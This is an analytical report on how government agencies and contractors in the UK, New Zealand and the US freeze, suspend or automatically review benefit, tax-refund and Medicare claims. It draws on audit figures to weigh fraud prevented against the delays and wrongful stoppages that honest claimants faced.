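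The payroll check would not have protected everyone. It does not cover the self-employed or people without a job, and 8,829 eligible claimants had to clear themselves by other means. Some of them might have passed the payroll check if they had not phoned first, but in a second answer titled *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026) said that HMRC could not fully separate them from the rest. The pilot ran the check at the start, yet 39% of the people whose payments it stopped were still eligible. They lost their payments because HMRC suspended them before making enquiries. It had done the same in similar small schemes, but the practice attracted little attention until HMRC applied it to 23,794 people.

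The travel data also seemed less accurate in the rollout. Of the matches that HMRC investigated, it confirmed 38% as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the drop to the phone calls, but the share of matches that claimants cleared by phone or with documents rose only from 34% to 37%, while the share that the payroll check cleared rose from 13% to 22%. The simpler check may explain part of the larger increase, and the five-year window some of the rest.

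### Why the published figures differ

Published counts of eligible people who lost their payments range from 3,673 to 17,048. They differ because of when HMRC or the auditors counted, whom they included, and an error in HMRC's records.

| Eligible people | Share of enquiries | Date of count | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,673 | 15% | 31 October 2025 | Cases HMRC had recorded as eligible so far |
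| 14,994 | 63% | 30 November 2025 | The same, with recording errors |
| 17,048 | 71% | End of December 2025 | The same, with recording errors |
| 14,156 | 59% | April 2026 | All eligible people, including those the payroll check cleared |
| 8,829 ("over 8,000") | 37% | April 2026 | Only eligible people who cleared themselves by other means |
| About 14,400 | 61% | 27 July 2026 | All eligible people, after further reviews |

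The 63% figure comes from a minister's answer, which The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* made public. HMRC had wrongly included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected series that Marks sent to the committee shows that HMRC had confirmed about 10,800 people, or 45%, as eligible by the end of November. The 63% was therefore wrong when published, but it happens to be close to the final result.

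The National Audit Office reported in its press notice that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8,000" eligible claimants without warning. That figure leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check later cleared. They had lost their payments in the same way, so the best count of wrongly suspended claimants is about 14,400.

Critics also quoted HMRC's early finding that only 4% or 5% of the people it had targeted were ineligible. That figure was too low because thousands of enquiries were still open.

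### People who did not reply

HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply and counts them as ineligible. In the corrected series, the number counted as ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Much of the increase must have come from people who never replied. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that about 5,600 open cases involved people who had not responded to letters, calls or other contact, so HMRC treated them as having left the country.

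Months of silence after a payment stops is reasonable evidence that a family has moved abroad, and stronger evidence than a missed first letter. A family that has moved may never see a letter sent to its old address, while a family at home that loses its benefit has a good reason to call. One mother told The Detail that she ignored the letter because she thought it was a scam. When her payment failed to arrive, she contacted HMRC, which restored it a week later.

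But silence can also mean that someone has moved house within the country, cannot cope with 70 questions or has given up. By July, about 300 people were no longer counted as ineligible, mostly because they had asked for a review and supplied more evidence. Marks's figures do not separate people who never replied from those HMRC confirmed were abroad. If one in ten of the remaining 9,300 were eligible, the ineligible share would fall from 39% to 35%. The phone calls could also have wrongly cleared people who had left the country.

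### What HMRC gained

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims, or almost three years of benefit for a family with two children. HMRC originally planned to save £128 million from 20,475 claims, which is nearly the same amount per claim. The estimate therefore depends on how many people HMRC counts as ineligible and how long it would otherwise have kept paying them. If one in ten of them were in fact eligible, the savings would be about £6 million lower.

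The projected return of 14:1 is based on savings of £389 million and costs of £28 million over five years, and includes some smaller checks on Child Benefit. The savings were projected from the pilot, and HMRC has not yet added the repair work to the costs. Marks now expects the travel-data scheme to save less than the £350 million the government announced. Even so, the British government usually asks for a return of only 3:1 from work against fraud and error. At the planned cost, meeting that target would require savings of £84 million over five years, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout has already saved £60 million.

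This calculation leaves out the burden on families. If each of the 14,400 eligible claimants spent four hours on letters and calls, they lost about 58,000 hours in total.

The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC "should not be deterred" from trying new approaches, provided that it manages the risks. HMRC argues that the alternative would be to ask every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, while the travel data let it contact fewer than 2% of them. That is a good reason to use the data, but it does not justify stopping payments before asking claimants, which HMRC no longer did when it restarted the scheme in March 2026.

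### Flags that do not stop payments

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer for injuries, uses an AI model to find people whose weekly compensation ACC might end. Staff review each flagged claim before ACC makes a decision, so a false positive takes staff time but does not by itself reduce the claimant's income. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*, an investigation for the broadcaster RNZ (Bradley, 2026), describes the process.

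The tool runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. It reads medical notes, letters from doctors, scans and transcripts of calls with case managers. It covers only minor injuries, such as sprains and strains, in people who have received compensation for at least 50 days. A flag creates a task for a case manager, who can refer the claim to a clinical adviser. In the trial, which began in October 2025, case managers had to review flagged claims within 72 hours.

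The first version of ACC's tool marked about 80% of claims for possible suspension, and staff who checked them found false positives. ACC adjusted the tool before using it widely, and it now marks about half. Since June 2026 it has flagged 2,117 claims (Bradley's report also gives the figure as 2,177), or roughly 85 a week. By comparison, HMRC opened over 5,000 enquiries in a week at its peak.

When staff manually chose which claims to review, clinical advisers recommended suspending about 15% of them. With the tool, this rose to 23.5%. More than three-quarters of reviews still don't lead to a recommended suspension, although some of those lead to extra rehabilitation or financial support.

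A higher rate of suspensions does not prove that the tool is more accurate. HMRC could check a flag against a payslip, but whether an old sprain still keeps someone from working is a medical judgement. The trial also aimed to increase the share of claims that ended in suspension, and the referral form included a question about why the case manager thought the incapacity was unrelated to the covered injury. That wording may have influenced the advisers. Formal reviews and appeals would be a better test, but ACC gave RNZ no breakdown of what happened to the flagged claims, so the tool's effect on them is unknown.

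The tool cannot explain the overall rise in suspensions. *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (NEWS WIRE, 2026) reports that ACC sent 68,147 suspension letters in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 17,310 in all of 2021. Even if every flag had led to a letter, the tool would account for about 3% of the 2026 letters. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, accused ACC of using the tool to cut costs aggressively. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that ACC denied this and said that it had always reviewed active claims and that people made all the decisions. The small number of flags supports ACC's position on the tool but does not explain why ACC sent the other 97% of the letters.

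## Why do locked-out people struggle to get back in?

An organisation can stop payments to a thousand or a million people with a single instruction. Letting them back in usually takes work on each account, such as a phone call, an identity document check, and a decision by someone with the authority to lift the block.

In late September 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, told Bank of America to freeze about 344,000 benefit debit cards, and the bank did so within days. By 10 December, EDD had verified the identities of only about 7,500 of the cardholders, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD’s Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021). At that pace, roughly 100 a day, EDD would have needed about two years to verify just the 72,000 frozen accounts that a consultant rated as low-risk.

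The bank had the technical means to lift freezes in bulk. In early October it unfroze 51,000 of some 53,000 other accounts within days of freezing them, because they did not meet EDD's criteria for fraud. But a freeze shifts the burden of proof, because the organisation then needs a reason to resume payments rather than a reason to stop them. Whoever lifts a freeze by mistake may also have to answer for the money.

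### The steps back

An account holder has to find out about the freeze, learn what to do, reach an office that can help, and prove who they are. Staff then have to look at the proof and lift the freeze.

Any of these steps can fail. A letter may go to an old address, or it may look like a scam, as one did to one of the parents whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped. The phone line may be full. A genuine document may not match the agency's records, or may sit in a pile of unopened mail. The person who accepts the document may not have the authority to change the account.

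If there are five steps and nine in ten people get through each one, fewer than six in ten will get back in at the first attempt. The others have to call again or resend their documents, which adds to repeat contact. In practice, the same people often fail at several steps, for example because they read English poorly or have no internet access. So more than six in ten may succeed the first time, but the rest are likely to fail again.

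### California's frozen cards

EDD was already behind when it froze the cards. It had received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as in April 2019. Staff had to process around 40% of applications by hand, according to *Improving California’s Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst’s Office, which advises the state legislature. A middle initial in place of the full middle name on a driving licence could be enough to send a claim to staff. In September, a team the governor had set up found that 1.6 million claims were more than three weeks late.

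Fraud was also rising. On 18 September, Bank of America sent EDD a list of more than 309,000 accounts it believed were fraudulent. EDD agreed that about 271,000 of them were and added 73,000 of its own, but it had no plan for finding and releasing the legitimate claimants among them.

EDD's usual identity check stops new payments but lets claimants spend the money they have already received. A card freeze is harsher because it also blocks access to that money.

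News outlets soon reported that people could not pay their bills or feed their families. On 5 October EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts, including the 73,000 that it had itself picked out less than two weeks earlier. EDD had done no analysis to support the change. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and insisted that EDD verify each claimant first.

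EDD could verify claimants but could not unfreeze their cards, and the bank would not unfreeze the cards until EDD had verified the claimants. This refusal probably protected some public money, but it left honest claimants stuck between the two organisations. EDD sent its first list of verified claimants, with 2,270 names, on 31 October, five weeks after the freeze. It kept no central record of which accounts were frozen, so it could not be sure of reaching everyone.

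Claimants also had trouble finding out who had cut them off. On 7 October EDD's director told legislators that the freezes were part of the bank's fraud protection, but did not mention that EDD had ordered most of them.

### Bank of America's own freezes

On 28 September, within days of EDD's instruction, the bank began a separate series of freezes, without telling EDD, on people who had reported unauthorised withdrawals from their cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described this in its *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

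Until then, the bank's staff could investigate a report by comparing the withdrawal's location with the customer's home, checking cash-machine footage or contacting the customer. Reports surged over the summer. Many came from real victims, but some came from criminals who were drawing benefits and wanted the bank to refund money they had withdrawn themselves.

The bank replaced these investigations with an automated filter that checked for three warning signs. If a report showed any of them, the bank rejected it and froze the card, so a person who reported a theft could also lose access to the rest of their money. An internal presentation that month acknowledged that identifying fraudulent accounts would require a detailed review of each one, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

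Almost every step in regaining access then failed. The bank did not mention the freeze in its rejection letters. From December, it sent a second letter several days after the freeze, but some customers never received one. People who phoned spent hours on hold, and some call agents wrongly told them that EDD had ordered the freeze.

The bank generally required these customers to verify their identity with EDD. It had met with EDD dozens of times that summer and should have known that EDD could not cope. In July EDD had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls per staff member. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. Customers could avoid going through EDD only if a hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press.

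In March 2021 the bank switched from freezes to blocks, which also stop all transactions but let customers prove their identity directly to the bank. So the bank had been able to offer customers a shorter way to regain access without giving up its fraud control. It kept relying on the filter alone until June, and by then had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports nationwide.

In 2022 Bank of America agreed to pay a $100 million penalty to the CFPB, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also expected the bank to pay customers hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation, according to its *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The OCC has since ended its order against the bank, as Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. Private lawsuits continue,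 and in August 2026 a federal judge allowed claims on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians to go to trial, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an announcement by Altshuler Berzon, one of the firms suing the bank.

### The claims suspended at New Year

In autumn 2020, EDD paused new claims for two weeks to work on old ones. It also introduced ID.me, a private online service that checks identities. The backlog of late claims fell from a high of 1.8 million to about 500,000 by mid-November.

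Around 1 January 2021, EDD suspended 1.4 million claims it considered potentially fraudulent. According to *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), a presentation by the Legislative Analyst's Office, EDD began notifying claimants on 6 January, apparently after their payments had stopped. Most of them had to verify their identity through ID.me to get their benefits back.

In its 2022 report, the Legislative Analyst's Office gave a lower number of suspended claims, 1.1 million, without explaining the difference. EDD eventually confirmed 600,000 of them as legitimate, which is 55% of the 1.1 million or 43% of the original 1.4 million. These claimants went several weeks without benefits.

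The remaining claims were not necessarily fraudulent. In a later presentation, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) pointed out that many people with genuine claims had already used up their benefits and had little reason to answer EDD's requests to verify their identity. Others may have given up after trying to send documents.

ID.me made restoration much faster. Several hundred thousand people got their payments back within weeks, whereas EDD took eleven weeks to verify 7,500 of the cardholders. But an online check helps people only once they know they need it, and EDD could have sent the notices before it stopped the payments.

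EDD's published backlog stood at just over 800,000 claims on 13 January, so it must have left out many of the 1.4 million claims that EDD had just suspended. EDD counted a claim as backlogged only when it was more than three weeks late, which is also why the suspensions cannot explain much of the backlog's rise since November. At least half of the backlogged claims were waiting for the claimant to send more information.

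Another mass suspension a year later appears to have been much more accurate. EDD suspended about 27,000 accounts belonging to supposed doctors and other medical providers, along with 345,000 disability claims linked to them or to other suspicious activity. Only about 1,100 of the providers, or about 4%, passed the ID.me check, according to EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates*. Some genuine providers may not have tried, but most doctors with patients waiting for benefits would have had a strong reason to. If nearly all the accounts were fake, EDD was right to suspend them before verifying them.

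### When no reply counts as fraud

When EDD had no record of a claimant's reply to a request for documents, it assumed it had deterred a fraudster. But some of these claimants may have replied, because each EDD field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail during the pandemic. Fewer than 1% of callers to EDD's call centres reached a member of staff.

EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims over this period, about a quarter of the total, for failure to respond to its requests. In almost all of these cases, claimants had not sent identity documents in time or EDD had not processed them. About 200,000 people appealed and 78% of them won. The success rate for everyone else would probably have been lower, because thieves rarely appeal. Even so, about 156,000 people had to appeal to overturn a decision about paperwork.

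Legislators did not see the scale of this at the time. They had required EDD to report how many claimants it found ineligible, but the 705,000 it reported left out those it had disqualified on procedural grounds.

Unanswered requests also inflate fraud estimates. The California State Auditor found that EDD paid about $10.4 billion between March and December 2020 on claims that might be fraudulent. EDD had been unable to confirm the identities of these claimants, who would include some honest people who gave up or whose documents EDD never processed.

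### What the freezes were protecting

Even after allowing for this, EDD lost a great deal of money to fraud. One address was linked to more than 1,700 claims. EDD estimated that it had paid $810 million to about 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of people in prison. The auditor estimated that EDD's checks had stopped about $12.8 billion in payments on suspicious claims.

Much of the money went out because staff could not keep up with the flagged claims. Until late July 2020, two employees went through daily lists that could contain more than a thousand suspicious claims and stopped the payments one at a time. Another check compared claims with employers' records and produced 840,000 matches between March and November, of which staff had reviewed only 113,000. EDD kept paying the matched claims until staff reviewed them. Continuing payments during a review backlog therefore helps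 thieves, but stopping them hurts honest claimants.

A mistake at EDD shows the drawbacks of both blocking and paying claims with identity problems. From April to August 2020, EDD lifted its block on these claims because managers wrongly believed that other safeguards would stop the payments. It paid $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners it later verified, and more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims whose owners it never verified. So more than half of the claims were genuine, but about two-thirds of the money went to the others. Most of the 77,000 received only backdated benefits, but these could be large. On one claim, EDD paid almost $22,000 for the previous 26 weeks before another safeguard stopped further payments. Holding back such lump sums would have prevented much of the loss without delaying anyone's regular weekly benefit.

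The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that EDD could have given people three weeks to verify their identity before it suspended their claims at New Year. The average state benefit was about $330 a week, and the federal government added $300. If all 500,000 claims that EDD did not confirm were fraudulent and still drawing benefits, three more weeks would have cost almost $950 million. The actual cost would have been lower, since some of those claimants were genuine and many had run out of benefits.

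On the same assumptions, three weeks' notice would have prevented a delay in paying about $1.1 billion of benefits to the 600,000 legitimate claimants. They eventually got their money, whereas money paid to a thief is usually gone, but people without wages cannot always wait. Some customers whose cards Bank of America froze faced eviction or had their cars repossessed.

EDD could have suspended the most suspicious claims immediately, such as the hundreds from a single address, and given the other claimants notice first. Checking identities before the first payment would have helped more. The state estimated that 94% of the suspected benefit fraud was in temporary federal programmes, which lacked the basic safeguards of the regular programme.

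### Tax refunds in 2026

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) routinely locks people out of their refunds. Its filters hold tax returns that may come from identity thieves, and taxpayers must prove their identity before the IRS releases the refund. The IRS held 2.6 million returns this way in the 2026 filing season, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. The previous year's figure was about 2.1 million, according to TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*.

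About half of the returns that the filters flag are legitimate. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) put the share at 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024 in a summary of its audit of the filters, *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026). If the share was similar in 2026, the IRS held the returns of about 1.3 million honest taxpayers.

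This share may be hard to reduce much further while fraudsters keep changing their methods. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds* reports that when the IRS changes its filters to catch new schemes, the filters also flag more legitimate returns.

The IRS cleared 955,000 of the 7.5 million returns that the filters selected in 2024 and 2025, or about 13%, without involving the taxpayer. For 2023 and 2024 returns that did require taxpayers to prove their identity, the IRS took an average of 13 days after they had done so to post the return to their account. Yet the Taxpayer Advocate said in a 2025 announcement that cases typically took several months to resolve, which suggests that most of the delay comes before taxpayers prove their identity.

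One likely reason is that it is hard to reach staff by phone. In the 2026 filing season, the line for people whose returns the filters had held received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19% of them. At that rate, someone who kept trying would need about five calls on average to reach a person. Many of the calls were therefore probably repeat attempts by the same people. Some taxpayers could also verify their identity online.

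Answering more calls would take staff away from other cases. The IRS had about 27% fewer employees at the start of the 2026 filing season than before the 2025 season. Answering calls quickly also requires some staff to be free when the next call comes in. In the 2023 season, when the IRS aimed for a high level of phone service, staff on its main lines spent almost 1.3 million hours waiting for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calculates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time. It had recommended the shift from phones to casework, although it also criticised the poor service on the identity line.

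Most taxpayers whose returns the IRS suspends do not wait long. During the 2026 season, the IRS suspended about 14 million returns, including those with simple errors, and about 1.1 million people received their refunds late, after an average of 5.5 weeks. The 1.1 million includes only people whose refunds had arrived, so it may leave out those with the longest waits. In all of 2025, 3.6 million refunds were late, with average waits of seven weeks for electronic returns and 14 weeks for paper ones, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *After ‘Smooth’ 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year*.

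The wait is far longer for actual victims of identity theft, such as taxpayers whose names a thief has used to file a return. More than 500,000 of them were waiting for the IRS to resolve their cases in 2026, and the average case took about 20 months, slightly longer than in 2023. Looser filters would spare some honest taxpayers a delay of weeks or months, but each thief they let through could leave another taxpayer waiting for almost two years.

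## Does automating claims shorten the wait or move it?

Organisations automate the ordinary work of deciding claims as well as fraud checks, and then often announce that people wait less. This can be true of one queue but not of the whole process. In British asylum casework, the queue for a first decision shrank while the queue for appeals grew.

In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, began using technology companies to vet certain treatments in advance, and many patients now wait longer. By contrast, the average wait for disability claims has fallen by more than 40% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses software to assemble the evidence.

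### How WISeR works

*Prior authorisation* is approval that a doctor must get from an insurer before treatment to be sure of payment. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, had mostly paid for covered treatments without it. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, introduces it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. The services include steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds, and implanted nerve stimulators. The trial runs until the end of 2031.

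The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the process in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The doctor's office sends a request, with the patient's records, to the company that covers its state, either through the company's online portal or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare payments. The company uses AI to help compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the company approves the request, it issues a tracking number for the office to put on its bill. Software alone cannot refuse a request, because a clinician must review every refusal. After a refusal, the office can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask for a discussion between doctors. It can also treat the patient anyway and appeal if Medicare does not pay.

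A doctor may skip the request. The patient gets treatment without delay, but the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. This moves the wait from the patient to the doctor, who provides treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

The company has 72 hours to answer a request, or two days if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. The deadline covers only the company's part of the work, so requests that go through the payment contractor can take longer. Resubmitting a request restarts the 72 hours. A patient whose doctor has to ask three times could wait for weeks without the company missing a deadline.

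CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings from its reviews, which in practice means a share of the value of the treatments it refuses. The company loses that payment if the refusal is overturned on appeal. It earns nothing from approvals and bears the cost of handling every request, including resubmissions. An automatic approval therefore costs it very little, and its least profitable requests are those that a clinician has to read at length and then approve.

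### Missed deadlines and an automatic yes

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. Status reports from the first few months show that companies had missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests, and that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. EFF criticises the programme and gives no overall share of late answers, so its account is better evidence that delays were common than of how long a typical request took.

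CMS launched WISeR six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. CMS kept to the date. Innovaccer replied that it would approve every request until its software was ready, and called this "the only path available". Approving by default is much kinder to patients than leaving them without an answer when no reviewer is free, but it also meant that Medicare would be paying for reviews that did not happen.

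Even so, Ohio providers complained in March of waiting weeks for answers, and one had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Either Innovaccer had stopped approving everything by then, or its approvals were not reaching the doctors, in which case hospitals could not act on them however quickly the software produced them.

The companies had a modest financial incentive to answer on time. CMS scores them on timeliness and accuracy, but EFF found that a low score reduces their payments by only 5% to 10%. CMS can also demand corrective action, as it did from Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, and can remove a company whose decisions are often inaccurate.

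### What the Washington hospitals measured

The most specific figures on waiting times come from Washington state. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Washington senator Cantwell, gives two sets from April 2026. The University of Washington's medical system said that answers took 15 to 20 days on average and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections. A Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight.

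The report lists earlier approval times at the university's hospitals of three days for a standard request and one day for an urgent one, but these seem to be targets rather than measured times. They match the deadlines that the report attributes to CMS under WISeR, and traditional Medicare had mostly not required approval for these treatments. In most cases, therefore, the wait for approval went from none to 15 to 20 days.

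The survey's two-week figure is a more useful baseline because patients have always had to wait for an appointment. Cantwell's text describes it as the time to get approval, but the table lists it as the time to complete the procedure. Only the table's description makes sense, since most patients at the time needed no approval.

Slow answers are enough to explain the whole range of waits in the survey. If a hospital books the appointment only after approval, an answer that takes 15 to 20 days extends a two-week wait to four or five weeks. A refusal and a second request extend it to six to eight weeks. One patient in the report, a 78-year-old retired postman with severe back pain, waited more than seven weeks. His first request was refused after at least 23 days, and the approval came 26 days later.

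If Virtix had kept to three days, hospitals could have requested approval while patients waited for their appointments, and few patients approved at the first attempt would have noticed a delay. So the requirement itself did not have to add two weeks to the wait.

More than 18,600 people in the state used these services through traditional Medicare in 2024, or about 51 a day. At that rate, by Little's law, a three-day wait would leave about 150 requests open at any time, and the wait the university reported would leave between 760 and 1,020.

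The programme also created work for the hospitals, which told the association they had added staff and hours to handle it. Only the employee who had submitted a request could see its progress in Virtix's portal, so colleagues could not follow up when that person was away.

Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, and Cantwell opposes the programme. The survey also reports ranges rather than individual cases. But the status reports that EFF obtained came from Medicare's side and describe the same problem.

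### Medicare's defence

CMS says it chose services with a record of fraud, waste or inappropriate use, and that some can harm patients who do not need them. Its examples include knee surgery for arthritis and electrical nerve stimulation. It has not changed the rules on what Medicare covers, and it left out emergency care. Doctors who get approval know in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly. CMS also planned to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

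On this view, the programme is meant to refuse some requests. According to EFF, two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, but that figure does not measure how many of the treatments were unnecessary. Measures of waiting time also cannot capture the benefit to a patient who avoids a useless operation.

CMS also expects the technology to make reviews faster. It wants companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible and to answer many in much less than 72 hours.

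Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. The payment rules may have encouraged this, but the mix of treatments, the quality of the paperwork and the strictness of the reviewers could also have contributed.

A high refusal rate also slows decisions, because clinicians must review each refusal and doctors resubmit some of the refused requests. If a company refuses 55% of requests and doctors resubmit half of those, it will handle about 138 requests for every 100 patients, and its clinicians will review about 76 refusals. If it refuses only 15%, it will handle about 108 requests and 16 refusals. The higher rate requires more than four times as much clinician time for refusals, and better software will reduce that time only if it also approves more requests.

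### From 141 days to 81

VA pays monthly compensation to veterans whose injuries or illnesses come from their military service. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), Margarita Devlin, VA's most senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81. By late summer it was 77 days, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*.

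VA uses "backlog" only for claims more than 125 days old. There were over 400,000 of these in 2024 and fewer than 70,000 by late summer 2026. About 600,000 claims of any age were unfinished in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that VA completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025 and 1,418,000 in fiscal year 2026 up to 22 March, or about 8,200 a day in both periods. By Little's law, that rate and an average wait of 77 days imply about 630,000 open claims, which is close to the actual number. So VA did not lower the average just by finishing easy claims and leaving the others to pile up.

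### What the tool does, and what else helped

The main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records for the facts a claim depends on, such as dates of service or whether a sailor's ship came within 12 nautical miles of a certain coast. It then shows the claims processor which requirements the evidence meets. The processor decides the claim, and VA says the tool never denies one. VA first used it for conditions that the law presumes result from military service, and now uses it for more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military.

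The tool speeds up the slowest stage. Paul Shute, a former VA official who directed its benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and making sense of evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was open, or about 121 days of a 141-day claim. In July 2026, 80% of open claims were at the evidence stage. If claims also spent 80% of their time there, that stage took about 62 of the 77 days. By this estimate, the evidence stage became about 59 days shorter and the other stages about five days shorter in total. The two percentages may be based on different definitions of the stage, but nearly all the gain seems to have come from the work that the tool is meant to speed up.

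That does not prove that the tool caused it. The evidence stage also includes waiting for records and medical examinations, some of which the pandemic had delayed. VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, many of whom would have become more productive by 2025. From May 2025, with a break from October to December, it also required 25 hours of overtime a month, which adds about 14% to a full-time employee's working month. Earlier periods of compulsory overtime had required 20 hours. However, Representative Nikki Budzinski said at a hearing in July 2026 that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025.

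No published figure separates the effects of these causes. VA was badly overloaded in 2024, and in the rework model an overloaded office gains the most from any tool that saves staff time. But overtime would also have had a large effect, for the same reason.

Employees disagree about how much time the tool saves. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss," and that he often had to find what it had missed. Budzinski said that VA's automated tools often produce incorrect information and slow production. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation from the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reports employees' complaints that the tool makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead VA to deny them.

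VA has known about such mistakes for years. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) says that an early version of the tool produced a summary with a warning that it did not cover every source of medical evidence. The War Horse reports that the same review found that the tool missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates, and that the inspector general accepted VA's improvements in December 2025.

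The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has not measured whether the tool saves time. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist that draws on earlier audits, reports that VA had yet to carry out 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021. It also warns that generative AI, which VA is considering for further automation, can make errors hard to detect. VA may face another surge of claims if it extends its list of conditions presumed to result from military service. A surge handled without compulsory overtime would test the tool much better than the past two years have.

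### Death benefits that no one checks

VA has automated more of the process for a monthly benefit paid to survivors of veterans who died from a service-related condition, using a different system from the disability tool. The software reads the scanned application and death certificate, applies fixed rules, approves the claim and writes the letter, sometimes without human involvement. Claims it cannot approve go to staff.

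The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample of 160 of these approvals to estimate the errors in about 8,100 made between September 2023 and August 2024. Nearly all had at least one, but most of the errors were in the paperwork:

| What was wrong | Estimated number of approvals |
|---|---|
| The decision did not properly list the evidence, and usually named only the death certificate | At least 8,000 |
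| The decision lacked the long explanation that VA's manual then required | At least 7,900 |
| The letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | At least 7,000 |
| An internal summary sheet listed items in the wrong order | About 6,500 |
| VA paid the wrong amount, or paid someone not entitled | At least 190 |

The evidence supported most of the approved payments. The inspectors found payment errors in nine of the 160 cases. Because they found so few, they published the low end of their estimate, which is 2% of approvals and $2.7 million. Their central estimate is about 5% and $6.7 million. In one case, described by Task & Purpose, the software took two days to wrongly approve $22,692 for the family of a veteran who had died of heart disease.

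VA says the automated decisions meet all legal requirements, but it agreed to improve the letters. It dropped the rule about long explanations in March 2025. Staff who handled claims by hand had often ignored that rule too.

The missing findings would have bound VA in any later review, so without them a survivor who disputes the amount may have to prove again what VA has already accepted. A system that follows fixed rules also repeats a mistake until someone changes the rules. A VA analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and VA closed the report that month without acting on it. The inspectors found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025.

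Few of these errors would appear in a queue, since a survivor who has just received a benefit has little reason to appeal. VA was also unlikely to find them in its own checks, because its checklist for automated decisions did not cover most of the paperwork.

### Are disability decisions getting worse?

VA reported that in spring 2026 it decided about 94% of individual medical issues in disability claims correctly, but only 83% of whole claims. The rates can differ because one claim often covers several conditions. If each condition has a 94% chance of being decided correctly, a claim with three has an 83% chance of having no errors. At 3 million claims a year, an 83% rate means around 500,000 claims with at least one error, though not every error changes the payment.

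These rates do not support the idea that speed has made decisions worse since 2025. Accuracy on individual issues was around 97% in spring 2022, fell to 90% by the end of 2024 while VA was training thousands of new staff, and then recovered as the wait shortened. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports a similar recovery for whole claims, from 79% to 83%.

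But VA measures its own accuracy. Lisa Van Haeren, an audit director in the inspector general's office, told Katz that VA uses a limited checklist and that her auditors find a higher error rate. If VA has used the same checklist throughout, the trend may still be right even though its accuracy figures are too high.

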